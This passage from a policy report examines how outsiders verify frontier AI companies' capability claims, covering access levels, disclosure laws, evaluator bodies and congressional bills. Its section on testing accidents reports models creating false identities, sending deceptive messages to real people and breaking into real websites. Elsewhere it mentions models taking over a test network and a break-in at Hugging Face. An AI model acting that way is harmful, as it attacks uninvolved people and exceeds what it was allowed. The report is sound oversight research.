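A larger problem is that companies don't have to publish at NeurIPS. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on its own website, so the conference's rules would not have applied. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit their most important technical work to conferences because peer review gives it credibility. That may be true of new methods, but a company launching a product gets plenty of attention without peer review. The list of materials would have more effect if regulators applied it to system cards.

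### How much access testers need

Outsiders also need enough access to run a good test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a group that includes Casper, divide access into three levels:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Basic facts, such as which safeguards are active | A minor update or a low-risk model |
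| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind each answer and train the model further on their own data | Its test methods, sample sizes and safeguard performance | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full test reports and transcripts | A decision to release that depends on the result |

AL1 is often enough to prove that a model can do something. AISI saw the Astra models take over its Zero Energy network just by giving them a task with their safeguards off. The higher levels matter more for claims that a model can't do something. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 3% of the time. A tester who asks ten times has a 74% chance of never seeing a correct answer, but a tester who can see the model's probabilities will find the 3% at once. Checking probabilities works for short answers, but not for an attack that takes hours. A tester who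 can train the model further can also bring out an ability that safety training has hidden.

Giving testers more access creates risks for the company. A tester can use a model's answer probabilities to work out parts of its design, and one who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what testers do and closing their accounts when the work ends. Other industries use similar controls, but some privacy technology that would allow deeper access is still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

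Time is the third part of access, and often the scarcest. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, testers can run existing tests but usually can't build a new scaffold or repeat a run that went wrong. Even 20 business days is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

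### Keeping dangerous details secret

The main objection to these proposals is that full disclosure would spread dangerous knowledge. For example, a detailed biology question can reveal to an attacker which technique matters.

Much of the information policymakers need isn't dangerous, however. The number of attempts, the token budget, the model version, the failing score and the agreement between graders would not help anyone make a weapon. Under STREAM, developers may remove the sensitive parts of a question as long as readers can still see how hard it is. They give the removed details to an independent body such as AISI, which adds a statement to the report. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that medical ethics boards already review confidential patient data and that security specialists examine software flaws before publication.

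Confidential review protects the information, but the public then has to trust the reviewers. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would choose the panel from national AI institutes and academics without company ties, exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years, and record who opened each file. The exclusions would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

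The reviewers' statement also has to be specific, because "We saw the details and have no concerns" gives a lawmaker very little information. Reviewers should say what they examined, what they asked for but did not receive, and whether the secret material changed the conclusion. METR did some of this in its review of Anthropic's research speed.

### What the law now requires

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, though the EU, China and South Korea partly did. Since then, the EU has added the most explicit requirement for outside testing, while California and New York have chosen to require only disclosure.

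The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, meaning roughly that they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have independent outsiders test their models. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

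The first exemption avoids repeating a test on nearly identical models. But it relies partly on similar benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores can differ a good deal once someone builds a better scaffold. The second exemption could excuse many companies while qualified evaluators are scarce.

The code is also voluntary. A company may use other means to show that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, including the power to demand access to a model.

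California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, does not require outside testing. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summary can be part of a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) includes the words "if any" when describing the evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

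New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill required outside audits, but lawmakers dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the published reports will have to contain the same information that California requires. Developers may redact the reports to protect trade secrets or security, but must justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

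| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Binding | Binding from January 2027 |
| Outside testing | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | Not required | Not required |
| Main audience for test results | The regulator | The public | The public |

The two American laws share a weakness, which is that "the extent" of outside involvement could describe either AISI's dozen runs on a hard network or a short review of the company's own scores. Readers will know which only if the company explains it clearly.

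The laws also rely on companies' own safety policies, but Stelling and colleagues found that many of these policies say only that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development. Such a vague commitment is hard to violate, and they note that it is unclear what would count as a violation in California.

New York will go further than California on incident reporting and enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new state office can demand more reports, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. But the definition of an incident covers only deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A case like the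 July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models might not count, because nobody reported an injury.

Both state laws apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on computing power because it is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues think computing power may be the only workable measure until governments can test models well themselves. They also think a threshold in the wrong place does little harm if it only causes extra paperwork. The threshold matters more for hacking than they suggest, since Aisle's scanner found real flaws in FreeBSD with a cheap model.

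### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability need special treatment because companies use them to justify releasing the model or removing a safeguard. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous results from the model. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training or by training the model further for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the company releases the model for download or someone steals it, because attackers can then do the same. The claim therefore needs stronger evidence if the model is downloadable than if it stays on the company's servers.

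The calculation and the proposed standards suggest these minimums:

| Claim | For a cheap, reversible measure | For a costly or lasting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model did this once | A specific account from the company, with the model version and any human help | Outsiders repeat the result or examine the full log |
| Rate: it succeeds this often | The number of attempts and how the company chose the tasks | Outside runs on new tasks, with a range of uncertainty |
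| Priority: no other model can do it | The same test on a few leading rivals | The same tools and budget for every serious rival, including private models if companies allow it |
| Uplift: it helps people do this | A comparison with people who have only ordinary resources | A randomised trial of realistic work, large enough to detect a worrying effect |
| Absence: it can't do this | A failing score set in advance, and full details of elicitation | Outside tests without safeguards, at an attacker's likely budget, repeated when better tools appear |

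## Who can verify a claim quickly

Officials can use good evidence only if it arrives before they decide. Except in the last row, each delay below is the time from the claim to the first outside result by the testers named.

| Claim | Outside result | Delay | What the testers already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Aisle's test of small models | Within 2 days | Published details of the flaws and public models |
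| The same | AISI's range tests | About 6 days | Finished ranges and access to the model |
| The same | VulnCheck's first count of CVEs | 8 days | A public database |
| The same | The scan of curl | 34 days | Expert maintainers, but no direct access to the model |
| o3's score on FrontierMath | Epoch AI's own test | About 4 months | The benchmark, but no model until its release |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed | METR's review | About 3 months | An agreement to see internal records |
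| AI's help to novices in a laboratory | Active Site's trial | Nearly 8 months from first session to publication | No comparable trial to copy |

Building a test usually takes much longer than running it. AISI spent months building its Zero Energy network, which GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over in less than a day. In April AISI could publish six days after the announcement because its ranges were ready and Anthropic had agreed to let it use the model. It may also have started testing before the announcement, so the work may have taken longer than six days. Aisle and VulnCheck didn't need permission because the flaws, the small models and the CVE database were public.

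Groups that respond quickly use whatever tests they have ready, which may not address the claim in the news. In the first eight days, Aisle tested other models, AISI used practice networks, and VulnCheck counted public records that were still nearly empty. None of them tested whether Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. The curl result took nearly four weeks longer than VulnCheck's count, but it came from maintainers who judged the model's own findings.

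Active Site had to design and pilot its laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 people before its trial could begin. In an essay for METR, a member of the trial team suggests a continuous trial as one way to shorten the wait, with researchers recruiting participants on an ongoing basis and observing how they did as companies released new models. That would remove most of the preparation for each model, but the cells would still take as long to grow.

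### Public bodies

The main difference between the bodies that do this work is whether a company can refuse them.

| Body | Main work | Access | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomy | Voluntary, sometimes before release and with safeguards off | Yes |
| CAISI | Tests of American and foreign models | Voluntary for unreleased models | Yes, unless the model is public |
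| EU AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act | Legal power to demand it | No |
| METR | Autonomy and AI research | Negotiated with each company | Yes |
| SecureBio | Tests of biological knowledge | Public models and some company arrangements | Yes, before release |
| Irregular | Hacking tests for AI developers | As a company's testing partner | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks and analysis of public evidence | Mostly released models | Rarely |

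AISI grew out of a taskforce that the UK government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Congress gave its American counterpart up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. Both figures are old, but the difference in funding may help explain why AISI has been able to build so many of its own tests. When the two institutes examined Kimi K3 together, they ran it on a range that AISI had built.

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. A draft bill would give it a basis in law and its own funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It currently relies on agreements with the companies.

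The US government has more influence than those agreements suggest, because a company that expects the government to delay its product has a strong reason to let officials test it. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of models before release. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, described this as formalising government approval of frontier models.

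These reviews may give officials a quick answer, but outsiders learn very little from them. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain standards they considered opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Semafor reported that only a few people had seen the framework and that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the discussions. Groups that seldom agree, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, protested together.

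The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body in the table that can compel a company to provide a model. It can also appoint independent experts to run the tests and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers suit an investigation better than a quick check, because the Office must ask for information and find it insufficient before it can test whether a company is complying.

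National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July, the network published advice for new outside testers on running existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions (NAAIMES, 2026). According to a summary by AISI, members agree that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, and that others should in principle be able to repeat their tests. A new tester can use these shared methods instead of inventing its own, but it still needs access to the model.

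### Private testers and the people they need

METR, a private group, took ten working days to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, mainly from Anthropic's own material, and 11 weeks to study the company's research speed. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, METR and similar small groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

SecureBio already has sets of questions about virology, so it can test a new model's knowledge soon after getting access. Testing what people can do with that knowledge takes much longer. Irregular, a commercial firm, tests models for their developers, so it gets early access, but those developers are also customers it wants to keep. Epoch AI can run its benchmarks on any public model without asking the developer, but it had to wait until o3 was released to test it.

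Newer organisations want to turn this work into a profession. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders assess a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. AVERI launched without the legal rights of a financial auditor. It may gain a foothold in Europe, where the code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

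Twelve research organisations have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an outside test, including enough technical access to examine the subject of the test. Charnock and colleagues note that such standards save time because a company and a tester don't have to negotiate every term from scratch. They also want testers to keep access to older models, since nobody can replicate a result on a model the company has withdrawn.

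A rough calculation shows how many people all this would take. The average number of reviews under way at once is

reviews under way = models per year × years per review.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, counts roughly five frontier AI companies. If each released a major model every two months, testers would face 30 models a year. With four weeks for each, the period the EU code treats as appropriate for most tests, there would be

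30 × 4/52 ≈ 2.3

tests under way on average. If every model had a review as long as METR's 11 weeks, there would be 6.3. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so those reviews would occupy about 16 people. Companies tend to release models in clusters, so the peak would be higher.

Finding even sixteen people is hard, because they need rare skills and AI companies want to hire them too. Anthropic, for example, offered a job to a member of METR's team. According to the essay for METR, the main obstacle to more laboratory trials is also a shortage of staff, especially people who can organise them, rather than a shortage of money.

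### Whether companies act on outside tests

A fast test achieves little if the company ignores the result. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety policies.

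Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. Casper and his co-authors found no specific and proportionate public response for 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company described a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the outside finding for it.

This definition is strict, so the remaining 14% is a minimum. Companies often fix a problem without announcing it, particularly when a tester has reported it privately before release. An outside test can also confirm something the company has already guarded against. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, 77 of the 179 (43%) would still have had no response.

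In 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from CAISI. A company can easily fix specific weaknesses like these, but it is much harder to say how it should respond to a finding that a model has become generally better at hacking, short of delaying the release or restricting who can use it.

Casper and his co-authors also found little public evidence of government responses. They found some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) and binding action for only one. They recommend formal duties to respond to findings and verify repairs, like those in food, drug and transport safety. Casper already favoured stronger oversight and had signed an open letter by evaluators, so it matters that other researchers can check the classifications against public documents.

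### What evaluators asked for

The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September. The signatories, more than 100 in number, included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Leaders of several AI companies had just called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The signatories welcomed this and set out what such evaluators would need before anyone should believe them:

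- independence from the company, editorial control, and no pay that depends on the findings;
- several organisations with different expertise, free to disagree in public;
- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with only temporary redactions for a short list of reasons;
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unwelcome finding;
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

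METR's review of Anthropic's research speed is the most thorough of its kind, but it did not fully meet these conditions because Anthropic controlled the redactions and dropped one of the planned questions.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that could do the embedded work, including METR, SecureBio and Active Site, so they have an interest in companies accepting it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the forum's members are too close to the industry and to one another. For example, one former METR executive who remains on its board advised the evaluation group Transluce when it started. Many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long worried that AI could cause a catastrophe.

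The letter's conditions would not prevent most of this. They rule out ownership by an AI company and other significant business with one, but they allow shared donors and staff who move between companies and evaluators. Banning such moves would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. Shared donors may matter more, because a second opinion is worth less if both groups started with the same beliefs about the danger.

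The way evaluators are paid is easier to reform than their careers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund, starting with a contribution from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for Active Site's trial. A common fund would stop a company from punishing its evaluator by withholding a fee, but the companies together could still let the fund run out of money. Each company would also still control its evaluator's access.

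### When a test reaches a real system

Testing a model that is good at hacking can itself do harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, AISI disclosed in August that models in its tests had taken 19 actions in July to try to compromise real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating false identities and sending deceptive messages. AISI traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they should not count as 19 independent failures.

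AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off their cyber safeguards, and not told them to stay offline. AISI did not know whether or when the models realized that the people were real. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can reach outsiders during a test, but weaker evidence that it would knowingly attack them.

OpenAI disclosed another accident the same day. Irregular had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access during a simulated attack, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. The week before, Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case. A person familiar with the tests told Axios that the companies and the testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

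These accidents slowed verification because AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber tests. Testers can avoid some accidents cheaply, for example by giving practice targets names and addresses that can't exist on the public internet. Live monitoring and tightly controlled connections cost more, and a small new auditor may not have them. There would be few auditors if each had to build its own secure facility, so it would make sense for several to share one.

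Better isolation also makes a test less realistic. On Zero Energy, for example, the models had no internet access. A tester could copy useful public websites into the closed network, but copying enough of the internet to match an attacker's resources would take a lot of work. Until someone does, a model's failure on an isolated network will be poor evidence that it would fail outside that network.

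### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. At the time it had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

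| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

In principle, this is the fastest of the current remedies. If the companies keep to it, auditors will already have contracts and access when the next striking claim appears, which could save weeks of negotiation. But the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. The four weeks between the meeting and the first deadline are also enough time to sign a contract, but not to build a new test.

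The auditors may not check headline claims. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, assigns them to monitor "model safety". The controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that a company has such controls without testing whether its model can do what the company announced. The published commitments also don't require auditors to release their findings.

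Each company chooses its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution inspections in Gujarat. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits had to be mandatory and independent (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). At the launch, the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026).

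### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for mandatory checks, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who does the testing:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
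|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |

The case for private verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. The Washington Examiner article argues that licensing would draw in money and talent to develop the tests faster than a single government office could. In a critique of another proposed framework, however, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thought government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five companies to examine.

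Both arguments have force. Several competing groups would probably invent more tests than one office, but an office with a legal right of entry could run existing tests sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology also warned about deadlines in the framework it examined. A company could have released its model if CAISI did not finish testing in time, so an understaffed CAISI would have made the requirement meaningless.

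The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. The July version, since revised, gave the new regulator 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the regulator's many other duties, including reviewing incident reports and granting the licences, and criticises the bill for barely setting up an office to carry them out. That version also required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry. Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, interprets this requirement as a lesson learned from finance.

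OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Both companies would be subject to whatever Congress passes, so their preferences are not neutral advice.

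The SAFE AI Act would give testers the earliest access, because they would examine models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Jacobs defended the act by saying "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

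Its main drawback is the wait. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow by a factor of

2^(18/4) ≈ 23

before the evaluators started. Tests that the regulator designed when the bill passed would probably be far too easy by then. Congress could reduce this problem by funding CAISI to build new tests during the wait.

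Government evaluators would not depend on a company's fees or goodwill, but they would answer to an administration with its own interests. The review of GPT-5.6 shows that a government can test a model quickly and tell the public almost nothing. A law would therefore help people outside government judge a claim only if it required evaluators to publish their findings and give reasons for anything left out.

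### Evaluators inside companies

Companies could give private evaluators access without waiting for a law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommended outside assessment "where appropriate", which left the decision to the company, but by September 2026 several leading companies had promised outsiders access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful.

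Embedded evaluators would save the most time on claims that depend on internal records, such as Anthropic's statement about its research speed. They could check a figure before the company published it. They would also see failed attempts and discarded runs, which outsiders almost never see. But after months of working in the company's office and keeping its secrets, they may come to share its assumptions.

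Bak-Coleman compares evaluators inside AI companies to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that has a legal right to enter the plants and limits how long an inspector can stay at one. Industry fees cover most of the agency's budget, but the plants don't choose their inspectors. Private evaluators inside an AI company would have none of these protections unless their contracts provided them. The SAFE AI Act is closer to the nuclear model than the companies' own offers are.

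*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. A shared AI tester could work quickly by keeping its tests and secure facilities ready for every member. But the companies would be paying their own examiner, and they would all have an interest in lenient tests.

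### Standing panels of experts

Some claims need a few specialists more than a large test. A standing panel could agree on confidentiality rules and check for conflicts of interest in advance, then start reading as soon as a claim arrived. CIRG's cryptographers published their assessment of Anthropic's lattice results on the day Anthropic released them, because several members had seen the results beforehand. The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for safety papers would work similarly, though it would start very small.

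Panels of specialists work best when the evidence fits in a document, such as a proof or a log. They are less useful for claims that take months of laboratory work to check. When the evidence has to stay secret, publishing dissenting opinions would help, since readers could at least see whether the panelists agreed.

A panel also needs a way to obtain evidence that a company would rather not share. CIRG could examine only what Anthropic released or chose to share. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the AI Office to a suspected large-scale risk. The Office can then investigate and demand access to the model.
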